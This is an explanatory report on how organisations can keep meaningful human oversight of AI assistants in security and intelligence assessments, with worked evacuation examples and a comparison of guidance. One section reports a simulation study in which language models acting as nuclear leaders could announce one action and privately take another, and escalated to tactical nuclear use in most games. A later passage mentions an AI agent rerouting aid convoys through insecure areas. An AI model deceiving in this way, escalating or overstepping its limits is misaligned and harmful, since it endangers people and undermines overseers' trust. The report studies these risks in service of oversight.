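People should decide how much risk to accept, whose safety counts and what to ask the assistant. The case for people estimating probabilities themselves is weaker, and it gets weaker as AI systems become more accurate. Human review can also do harm if the reviewer overrides good advice, takes too long or gets the blame without having any real control.

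Supporters of human control make four main arguments: people know things the model does not, somebody must answer for the outcome, acceptable risk is a matter of values, and analysts who stop practising lose the skill to check the model's work. All four are described as arguments for "human judgement", but they are reasons to keep different things under human control.

### Knowledge the model does not have

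Some of what the security manager knows is easy to put into words, such as the planned strike in the control tower, but some is harder to express. Robinson (2024) applies the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, that "we know more than we can tell", to intelligence analysis. A driver who has crossed the same checkpoint 200 times may feel that something is wrong this morning before he can say what.

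If the manager can state a fact, she can usually give it to the assistant. Her knowledge is then a reason for her to keep supplying information, but not necessarily a reason for her to make the estimate. A more accurate model would still lack any facts it hadn't been given, but connecting the assistant to her incident log and the drivers' radio reports would leave far fewer facts missing.

The driver's feeling is harder to replace but harder to trust, because prejudice can feel just like experience. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research on officials who receive advice from algorithms, such as scores for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same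 score, though many of them probably thought they were using their experience.

Local knowledge does sometimes help. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. The manager can find out which group her drivers resemble by recording each warning and what happened next. If trouble has followed a driver's bad feelings six times out of ten, his warnings are useful even if he can't explain them.

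### Somebody to answer for the outcome

If a convoy leaves on an assistant's advice and a driver dies, his family will want somebody to explain the decision. The organisation may need to discipline or dismiss whoever made it, and a court may want to question them. A language model can't be held accountable in any of these ways. GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* reports that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, made a similar point when she asked who takes on the risk and makes the decisions once AI has sped up the processing.

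This argument would still hold if models improved, because someone must answer for the errors that remain, even if there is only one in 1,000 cases. For intelligence work, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, places part of that responsibility on the body that produces an assessment. That body remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it.

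It is unfair to hold someone responsible for something they could not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed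 it primarily on human error.

Green finds the same pattern in government. Leaders can praise an algorithm when it works and blame the person using it when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These cases are an argument against giving people responsibility without control, not against human responsibility itself. Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because holding a machine accountable does little for justice or the public. Operators are not always blamed, either. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of seeing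 the malfunction, and because months of inquiry had already established the fault by the time the accidents became public.

In Birmingham, too, long inquiries looked beyond the person who worked most directly with the software. The police watchdog is investigating the conduct of five people, four of them senior officers.

The security manager should be held responsible to the extent that she could have acted differently. Suppose she has two minutes to approve each evacuation message, cannot see the assistant's sources and has no authority to delay. Her approval then adds very little safety, even though it puts her name on the message. The director who chose the system and set the two-minute limit should answer for most of the consequences.

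### The 2% threshold

Suppose evacuating the staff costs $400,000. If they stay, the organisation loses nothing unless there is an attack, in which case it values the loss at $20 million. With a chance of attack *p*, the expected cost of staying is *p* × $20 million. Leaving therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 400,000 / 20,000,000, or 2%.

At the 2% threshold, 49 out of 50 evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary, but all 50 together cost $20 million, the same as one attack. A director who evacuates five times without an attack may therefore have been right every time.

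A model may be able to estimate the chance of attack, but the $20 million depends on how the organisation values deaths, injuries and damage, and on whose deaths and injuries it includes. The table shows four invented organisations that all accept the same forecast of a 3% chance of attack.

| What the organisation counts | Cost of leaving | Loss if staff stay and somebody attacks | Leave above | Decision at 3% |
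|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | $400,000 | $20 million | 2% | leave |
| The same harm, valued twice as highly | $400,000 | $40 million | 1% | leave |
| Less weight on the safety of local staff | $400,000 | $8 million | 5% | stay |
| Also the harm to patients whose clinic would close | $2.4 million | $20 million | 12% | stay |

Even a perfect forecast would not settle their disagreement, and later events could not show which of them chose the right values. An attack would not prove that local drivers' lives should have counted for more, because how much those lives should count doesn't depend on whether an attack happens.

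Directors implicitly limit the value they put on lives whenever they decide whether to stay, even though some will object to pricing lives. If a director would stay despite a 5% chance of attack to save $400,000, she is acting as if the loss from an attack were worth less than $8 million. An assistant can help her by pointing this out, or by noticing that she has valued a foreign manager's life at ten times a local driver's.

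The formula also omits the danger of evacuating and assumes that evacuation would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles to 4%. Using expected cost also means treating a 2% chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $400,000. An organisation that would have to close after losing $20 million could reasonably leave at a lower chance.

People should keep the value choices even if a model might make them better, because the argument rests on who has the right to make them. A model could apply the same weights to everybody at three in the morning, when a tired director might favour the people she knows. That would be a good reason to ask for its opinion. But the staff agreed to work for an organisation whose director they can question and whose board can replace her, not to have a model's weights decide for them.

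People can still choose the values without deciding each case from scratch. The director could set the 2% threshold in January, after talking to the staff, and have a system alert her whenever the estimate passes it. Seeing an estimate can change people's priorities. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight, compared with other considerations, after seeing a risk score. The director should therefore decide how much closing the clinic would harm its patients before she sees the chance of attack.

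### Skills that fade

In 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. The remedy was to lower the nose, but one of the younger pilots kept raising it. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

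Elish points out that the two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. Research on automation has found that skills decline when a machine takes over and that pilots' awareness generally falls. The aircraft's design was also at fault, because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles, so it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle.

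The security manager would face a similar problem if the phone network failed during an election week, after her assistant had drafted every assessment for two years. She would have to work out what was happening from radio calls and decide which ones to believe. A junior colleague who had never written an assessment alone would find this even harder. That colleague would also be a worse reviewer on ordinary days, because people learn where drafts go wrong partly by writing bad ones.

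More accurate models would leave fewer errors to catch, so a team would need the skill less often. But people would also get less practice, so they would be less prepared when the model failed or the connection dropped.

Aviation accepted some loss of manual skill in exchange for automation, and Elish acknowledges that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. An organisation might reasonably accept some loss of skill too, if its assessments improved enough. The evidence on skill loss comes mostly from aviation, though, and an analyst's judgement about a country may fade faster or more slowly than a pilot's ability to recover from a stall. The risk of losing skill is therefore a good reason to practise regularly without the assistant, but not to give it up altogether.

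### When human control makes things worse

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the role they give people.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | a person who approves everything satisfies the rule |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
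| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | the documents do not define it, and its main elements seldom improve decisions |

Meaningful involvement means that the official can reject the advice, understands the system and considers all the relevant information, but each of these has problems in practice. Officials who can reject advice often reject good advice, explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and automation bias persists after training. Green adds that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one oneself. Staff must also find mistakes in a system that their organisation usually adopted because it outperforms them in some way.

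The more accurate an assistant is, the fewer of its calls a person can override and still improve the results. Suppose an assistant makes 100 yes-or-no calls and gets 90 right. If a manager overrides 20 of them, at most 10 of her overrides can correct a mistake and at least 10 must create one, so at best she breaks even. To improve the results, she has to override fewer than 20 calls and be right about more than half of those she changes. If the assistant gets 98 right, she has to override fewer than four.

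This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. With the figures in the evacuation example, one missed attack is as bad as 50 needless evacuations, so a manager who overrides the assistant only to be more cautious could be wrong most of the time and still reduce the expected harm. But if the assistant's advice already reflects the 2% threshold, she would count the same caution twice. She needs to know whether the assistant is giving her a probability or a recommendation.

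Policies that require a human decision can also contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that advice can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so advice that must never change a decision is useless. A security policy that "AI informs but never influences the decision" has the same problem.

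Review also takes time. If the first convoy has to leave by 07:30 for both trips to finish before the curfew, a 45-minute review that starts at 07:00 strands 18 people overnight. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that intelligence agencies are no longer short of information, and that the difficulty now is applying judgement quickly enough for the result to matter. The foreword to the CETaS report warns that refusing to use AI is also risky, because analysts could be overwhelmed by data and miss emerging risks.

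One response is to divide the work by speed. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, proposes giving AI the tasks that people are too slow for, under human direction, and leaving interpretation, judgement and accountability with people. In an evacuation, an assistant could recalculate arrival times every minute and send messages that the manager approved last week. The division fails when a fast task includes a judgement, such as telling a driver to turn back when that may mean leaving somebody behind.

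Green's evidence is limited here because most of it concerns predictions from before today's AI assistants, such as risk scores in courts. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Review probably works better than it does for such forecasts when people can check a claim against a source, as the manager can by opening the bridge closure notice.

Green wants institutions to take more responsibility for overseeing algorithms, without abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

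That is a good rule for the Home Office's asylum tools. It suits a small aid office less well, because nobody there can hold a public consultation. An intelligence agency could publish only part of its case. Prior approval also cannot show whether the bridge is open today. But any organisation can adopt the burden of proof, so that whoever introduces an assistant should have to show that the planned review catches errors, rather than assume it does because a person carries it out.

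### The debate in the CIA's journal

Even a careful reviewer normally checks the answer to a question that somebody has already framed. In the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, a National Intelligence University researcher argues that generative AI influences how analysts define a problem and which options they consider, both at the start and each time they return to it. Analysts may then drift towards the most common interpretation. Junior analysts may also learn less, because they have fewer discussions with the mentors who would have taught them to think a problem through.

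The evacuation example shows how much the framing can matter. It offered only two options, to leave or to stay. Suppose the organisation could also send most of the staff home for $100,000, which would reduce the loss from an attack to $8 million. At a 2% chance of attack, the expected costs are:

- **Everyone stays:** 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000
- **Everyone leaves:** $400,000
- **Most staff leave:** $100,000 + 0.02 × $8 million = $260,000

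The third option is the cheapest when the chance of attack is between about 0.8% and 3.75%. An assistant that compared only the first two options could get every number right and still cost the organisation $140,000, and a reviewer who checked its numbers would find no error.

Better forecasts would not fix this, and they might make people less likely to question the options. But people also frame problems badly, often by repeating the question their director asked last year. A good assistant could have suggested the third option if asked. This is a reason for people to define the problem before the assistant does, and then ask it what they missed.

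The researcher also asserts that AI cannot think, and adds that a language model will describe itself as unable to generate new knowledge. Such a description is poor evidence because it mostly reflects what developers trained the model to write. The argument about framing does not depend on whether AI can think, since a model that reasons well could influence an analyst's view of a problem even more.

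Other articles in the journal disagree about the main danger. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence work itself as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so she relies on an intelligence service to observe for her and interpret what it finds.

Giving work to a model extends a chain of delegation that already exists. A director has always relied on information from her security manager that she could not check, but she can ask how the manager knows it and remember whether the manager was right last time. An AI system can have a track record too, and on some forecasting questions its record is now better documented than most managers' records. Delegating to a system is harder when nobody has recorded how it performs on the task, or when the next version replaces it after three months.

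Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees the greater danger in moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he argues that AI is increasing the pressure for radical change to meet customers' demands, and that without it the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the same journal, proposes a change of this kind, in which people and AI would collect, analyse and distribute information at the same time instead of in sequence. That would be faster, but the traditional sequence has a natural pause for review before anything goes out, and a continuous process would need one built in.

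In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, worries more about what speed does to analysts. He argues that platforms that reward fast, easily readable work gradually make it harder for analysts to seek deeper understanding or withhold a conclusion. Nobody intends this effect, and it rarely shows up as an immediate error.

The last point makes his claim hard to disprove, but a team could look for signs of it. For example, the manager could count how often "we do not know" appeared in her assessments in the year before the assistant arrived and the year after. A sharp fall would be worrying unless her sources had improved. Better tools might also help. According to The Cipher Brief, well-designed AI tools could let analysts record the alternatives they considered and the biases they weighed in their sources, most of which don't appear in a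 finished report.

Schlickenmaier and Edmondson could both be right, because some decisions benefit from speed and others don't. If the convoy must leave by 07:30, a rough answer at 07:00 is more useful than a thorough one at 09:00. The decision on whether to keep the northern office open for another year can wait until somebody understands the district. An organisation goes wrong when it buys a fast system for urgent decisions and then uses it for ones that can wait.

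### What models chose in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on what models do when nobody has to approve their choices. In the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

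On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Opponents reduced their aggression only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

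| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more than any other model's when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage and it lost every game. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

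These results are weak evidence of how often an AI system would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The states were fictional, every game had a winner, and some instructions pushed the models to act, for example by warning that an opportunity might not come again. Conceding territory might save a real country, but in this game it mostly helped the other side win. The study also had only 21 games, and because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

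The tournament also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. That study is more direct evidence that models differ from people, but it dates from 2024 and tested older models.

The differences between the models are more useful to a security team than the 95% figure. In one scenario about defending an alliance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack and ended in 16 turns. Payne had not specified in the code what the leaders should ultimately value. GPT-5.2 often put avoiding escalation first, while Claude was willing to risk escalation to protect its state's reputation.

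An organisation that let a model decide when to evacuate would therefore be adopting the model's priorities, which might change in the next version. The effect of deadlines is a particular concern because people are most tempted to hand over a decision when time is short. Before relying on an assistant's advice, the manager could describe the same situation in two new chats, once with no time limit and once with the curfew two hours away. If the second answer is bolder, she should check whether the curfew justifies the difference.

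## How can a team make human review work?

Human review is more likely to work if the analyst has done most of the checking before the reviewer opens the draft. Experiments support some of the steps below, while others rest on expert advice. Thorough checking can take as much time as the AI assistant saved, so a team has to decide which claims to check thoroughly.

### One report, from request to decision

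On Monday, the director asks the security manager whether the northern office should stay open during election week. The director wants a written answer by noon on Thursday. The manager will use an AI assistant to search the news and draft the background. In the table, "recommended" means the case for a step rests on guidance and past failures.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
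| Limit what goes into the assistant | names or plans leak | recommended |
| Write down a view first | the machine's answer replaces the analyst's | tested on other tasks, with partial success |
| Open the source of each important claim | invented or misread facts | automatic link checks tested, checks by people recommended |
| Ask for the opposite case | the draft favours the expected answer | recommended |
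| Mark what AI contributed | the reviewer doesn't know where to look | recommended |
| Give the draft to a second person | the writer can't see her own mistakes | recommended, with mixed results for reviewers in general |
| Name the person who decides | everyone assumes somebody else checked | recommended |

How much of this a report needs depends on what people will do with it. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI*, a voluntary framework for aid organisations funded by the British government, sort uses of AI into three tiers:

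- **Tier 1:** advice that is easy to reverse and does not directly influence decisions affecting people, such as a summary of internal notes
- **Tier 2:** output that influences priorities or operational decisions, with a person still overseeing them
- **Tier 3:** output that directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information, where mistakes are costly

A team that is unsure which tier applies should choose the higher one. The manager's report belongs in tier 2 at least, and in tier 3 if closing the office would also close a clinic. The tier applies to a way of using AI, not to each document. McElhinney and colleagues expect the tier 2 process to take one to two weeks, so the manager needs to have finished it before Monday's request arrives.

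### What to keep out of the assistant

In a companion volume of tools, also called *SAFE AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) describe how an ordinary drafting job can put people at risk. A staff member uses a free AI tool to write a general report on the dangers facing a community. The text includes enough detail to identify and locate individuals, and the tool's terms let the company store it.

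The manager needs a rule that staff can remember. One possibility is to sort information by the harm it could do:

| Information | Example | Where staff may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | a road closure notice | any assistant the organisation has approved |
| Internal, but unlikely to hurt anyone | an anonymised incident log | an assistant whose contract limits storage and bars training on the data |
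| Could get somebody hurt | a convoy's departure time, or who gave a warning | a model on the organisation's own computers, or no assistant |

Removing names is often not enough to hide who someone is. Suppose her notes say, "Samuel, who brings the clinic's cash north every Tuesday at seven, says the sergeant at the bridge asked him for money." Without the name, anyone in town could still identify the driver who carries cash on Tuesdays. A safer version is, "A member of staff says an official on one of our routes asked for money this month." With that, she can still ask the AI assistant how organisations usually handle such demands.

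The safer version doesn't name the bridge, so the assistant can't search for news about it. She can use two chats instead. In one, she asks about the bridge by name without mentioning her organisation, and in the other, she asks about the demand for money without naming a place. She then combines the answers herself. Some assistants carry information from one chat to the next, so she should turn that feature off first.

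Timetables need similar care, since "sixty staff, six vehicles, leaving at 06:00" is enough detail for someone to ambush the convoy. She can call the places A and B and move every time, including the curfew, by the same number of hours, so that the arithmetic still works.

An assistant may also read information that nobody typed into it. McElhinney and colleagues give the example of a free productivity tool that requires access to staff calendars and messages. The manager should check those permissions as carefully as she checks her own prompts.

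### Writing down a view first

Before she opens the assistant on Monday, the manager writes four lines and emails them to herself, which fixes the date:

> I would keep the office open with twelve staff. I think there is a 15% chance that the airport road will be blocked for a day or more. The last two elections here were quiet. I would change my mind if the bus company suspended its service.

This guards against anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. CETaS gives the example of an AI-based report that predicts an imminent attack. Decision-makers may still feel threatened after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower.

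As the pathologists showed, deciding first protects only partly. The written view is most useful after the assistant has answered. Suppose the manager wrote down a 15% chance of a blocked road and the assistant then puts it at 25%. She should raise her figure only if she can name the fact that changed her mind, not because the assistant sounded sure.

At tier 3, McElhinney and colleagues recommend that staff record a brief reason both when they accept the AI's output and when they override it. This is sensible because requiring a reason only for disagreement would make agreement the easier choice.

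### Opening the sources

By Tuesday afternoon, the assistant has produced a draft with 40 factual claims. The manager numbers them and marks the eight that could change the director's decision. For each of the eight, she opens the source, finds the sentence that supports the claim and notes its date. Four of her results, invented for this example, show why checking that a link works is not enough.

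| Claim in the draft | What she found | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| The airport road reopened on Monday | the article was from the previous year | phoned a driver, who said it was still closed |
| Police recorded three robberies on the river road in April | the figure covered the whole province | deleted the claim |
| Two news sites report that the opposition has called for calm | both had copied one party statement | attributed it to the party |
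| The last flight leaves at 17:00 | the airline's page said 15:00 | corrected the time |

If she can't find support for a claim, she should delete it or write that she does not know. Asking the assistant whether the claim is true would not help, because she would have to check that answer too.

McElhinney and colleagues make a sensible exception for staff who use an unchecked summary only to decide whether a document is worth reading, and then discard the summary. If anyone uses it for later work, a person should verify its content and confirm its sources. The risk is that a summary written to help someone decide what to read ends up being used for later work. In one of their examples, colleagues use an AI summary of a situation report to discuss staff movements, but the summary has left out a key development.

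### Asking for the opposite case

On Wednesday morning, the manager's draft recommends keeping the office open. She starts a new chat, supplies the checked facts and asks for the strongest case for closing it. She then opens another new chat and uses the same wording to ask for the strongest case for keeping it open. If she saw only one case, she might be persuaded by how well the assistant argued it, even if the case itself was weak.

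She should treat both answers as lists of things to check. She can't check a claim as vague as "Tensions could escalate rapidly", but she can check "The office's only fuel supplier may close for the election" with one phone call. If it is true, the office may have no power by Wednesday of election week.

Officials in the CETaS study also suggested using AI to challenge assessments, including those from other AI models. But an assistant bases its challenge on the facts the analyst gave it. She should also ask a colleague in the northern office, who might object that the landlord has already sent his family away.

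### Marking what AI contributed

The manager attaches a note for her reviewer:

> An AI assistant found the news reports used in paragraphs 2 to 4 and drafted paragraph 5. I opened the sources for the eight starred claims but have not checked the others. The assistant put the chance of a blocked road at 25%. I have kept my own estimate of 15%, which I wrote first, and the recommendation is also mine.

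She helps the reviewer most by saying that she has not checked the other 32 claims. If she had written only "Produced with the help of AI", that would also be true, but the reviewer would not know where to start.

Labelling advice as AI-generated may not make people read it more carefully. In the experiment with cadets, it made little difference whether advice supposedly came from a person or an AI system. In an exercise that CETaS ran in January 2024, however, sixteen senior officials worked through an invented election security scenario using made-up results from an AI system for classifying information. They scrutinised these results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources they could understand.

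That caution could protect them from a false report but could also lead them to neglect a true one. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The exercise was small, the officials knew researchers were watching, and many people have become more used to AI since then. Still, the finding is a reason to tell the director how the manager checked a claim, and not only that AI was involved.

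### A second reader and a named decision-maker

On Wednesday afternoon, the draft goes to a colleague who used to run the northern office and had no part in writing it. The manager does not tell him which answer the director prefers. "Please review" invites him to read from top to bottom and correct the commas, so she gives him four tasks:

1. Before reading the draft, write down the three facts that would matter most to the decision.
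2. Open the sources for the starred claims again.
3. Phone one person who is not mentioned in the report.
4. Say what is missing.

The first task lets him notice an omission before the draft shapes his view of the problem. The phone call adds a source that the writer did not choose. West Midlands Police lacked this kind of independent check.

McElhinney and colleagues apply a similar principle to AI systems, recommending that the team that builds a system not also approve its use. An office with only two analysts might need a reviewer from headquarters or another aid agency, and may have to anonymise the draft before sharing it.

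On Thursday, the director decides. The report names him as the person responsible, and he records his decision, his main reason and what would make him reconsider. He must be free to delay the decision or reject the recommendation. The manager is responsible for the quality of the assessment, and the director is responsible for what the organisation does with it.

McElhinney and colleagues also want each AI system to have a single senior owner, and someone with the authority to pause or stop it. The owner may not be the director, who can decide to keep the office open without knowing that the assistant's supplier changed the model last week. But somebody in the organisation should know about the change.

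### Where the guidance differs

Four sets of recommendations cover much of this procedure, although their authors wrote them for different readers. The police inspectorate for England and Wales published its own in September 2026, after its inquiry into the Birmingham match. The National Intelligence University researcher who warned that AI influences how analysts frame problems made five:

- separate AI contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts
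- protect dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques
- use several AI models together with human judgement
- train analysts to understand AI's limits
- keep audit logs, and review what went wrong after mistakes

| Guidance | Intended for | When to disclose AI use | How checks vary with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElhinney and colleagues | aid organisations | label AI-generated text, and tell people when AI shapes decisions about them | three tiers |
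| Police inspectorate | police forces and event safety groups | event organisers and group members should declare it | a person always verifies AI material |
| University researcher | US intelligence agencies | mark AI's part and describe the prompts | no scale |
| CETaS | UK intelligence assessment | depends on how much AI influenced the judgement | expert briefings before high-stakes decisions |

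According to Police Professional, the inspectorate wants chief constables to have robust quality checks for intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. It also wants the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to cover AI in its guidance on managing intelligence. The UK Resilience Academy is due to publish revised guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026, including the rules on declaring and verifying AI material.

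The sharpest disagreement is over disclosure. CETaS argues that AI may play such a small part in an assessment that mentioning it would overload readers, or even lead them to give the tool too much weight. Most people it consulted thought a final report would usually need only a statement that AI had been used.

A threshold based on influence is hard to apply because an analyst has to judge the influence before knowing about the error. The invented West Ham match was one line of background in a police report, and the report's author could easily have thought the search too minor to mention. But if staff must declare every spelling correction, every document will soon carry the same label and nobody will read the label.

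A better rule is to tell the reviewer about any fact, estimate or argument that came from AI, and to tell the director only what affects how far he should trust the conclusion. CETaS similarly recommends giving everyone a plain assessment and providing more technical detail on request. The manager should keep the full prompts on her organisation's own system, because a log of her questions would be useful to a kidnapper.

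People affected by a decision are a third audience. Only McElhinney and colleagues give them a right to know, arguing that people cannot challenge an automated decision they do not know about. An intelligence agency could rarely tell the subjects of its assessments, but an aid organisation can tell patients that AI helped it decide which clinics to close.

Matching checks to stakes is sensible, but the details are difficult. The tools by McElhinney and colleagues have contradictory entries for tier 1. Under one, human oversight is recommended but not required, and AI may act alone. Under the other, a person must review all output before anyone acts on it, which is the safer rule for a security team. At tier 3, the tools restrict AI to an advisory role in all sensitive and security-related decisions. Their example of the risk is an AI agent that reroutes aid convoys through insecure areas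 to improve efficiency.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

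Several security uses are on the high-risk list:

- **Policing:** assessing whether someone may become a victim of crime, how reliable evidence is or, within limits, whether someone may offend
- **Borders and asylum:** assessing the security risk that a traveller poses, or helping officials examine asylum claims
- **Emergencies:** sorting emergency calls and setting priorities for sending help
- **Infrastructure:** acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity

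A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Country assessments and office evacuation plans are not on the list, so the manager's report would normally fall outside Article 14 even if she worked in the EU.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

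Article 14 requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face. At least two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could give them every power the article lists and still not know whether they notice mistakes.

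### What checking costs

Suppose the manager would need eight hours to write the report by hand, but only two with the assistant. Tracing all 40 claims at six minutes each adds four hours. Anonymising her notes, asking for the opposite case and marking the AI's contributions add another two. The total is again eight hours, so she has saved no time, and the second reader's time is extra unless he would have reviewed a handwritten report anyway.

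CETaS warns that checking AI output by hand could use up any time saved. It also cites a 2019 study by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year. That is a little over an hour and a half per working day, enough to check about 16 claims at six minutes each.

The manager can save time by tracing only the eight decisive claims and a random eight of the other 32, which takes about 1.6 hours instead of four. The random checks are good at exposing a very bad draft. If 20% of those 32 claims were false, she would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8⁸), assuming she recognises a false claim when she opens its source. If only 3% were false, the chance would be about 22%. Finding no false claims in the sample therefore doesn't show that the rest of the draft is correct, and the director should not rely on the claims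 the manager did not trace.

A shorter report saves even more checking time. An assistant can produce 40 claims almost as easily as 12, but each extra claim takes a person as long to check as any other. If only eight of the 40 could change the decision, the manager should ask whether the report needs the other 32.

In an emergency, the analyst may have 20 minutes. She could spend one minute writing down her view, ten phoning people about the two facts the decision depends on, and the rest talking to the director, leaving the opposite case until later. She should have settled the confidentiality rules and who makes the decision long before the emergency.

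### Testing the reviewers

The manager can measure whether her review catches errors. She takes an old assessment, inserts ten false claims and gives it to a colleague who knows it is a test but not how many errors it contains. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a wrong closing time or a figure for the wrong province, because obvious mistakes would make the review look better than it is. Afterwards, she destroys the altered copy so that nobody uses it by accident.

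If the colleague finds six of the ten errors, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, so one test is too small to justify trusting him with an unchecked draft. But the team can learn from the four errors he missed straight away. If all four had working links to real pages, the team knows that its reviewers are checking whether sources exist without reading them.
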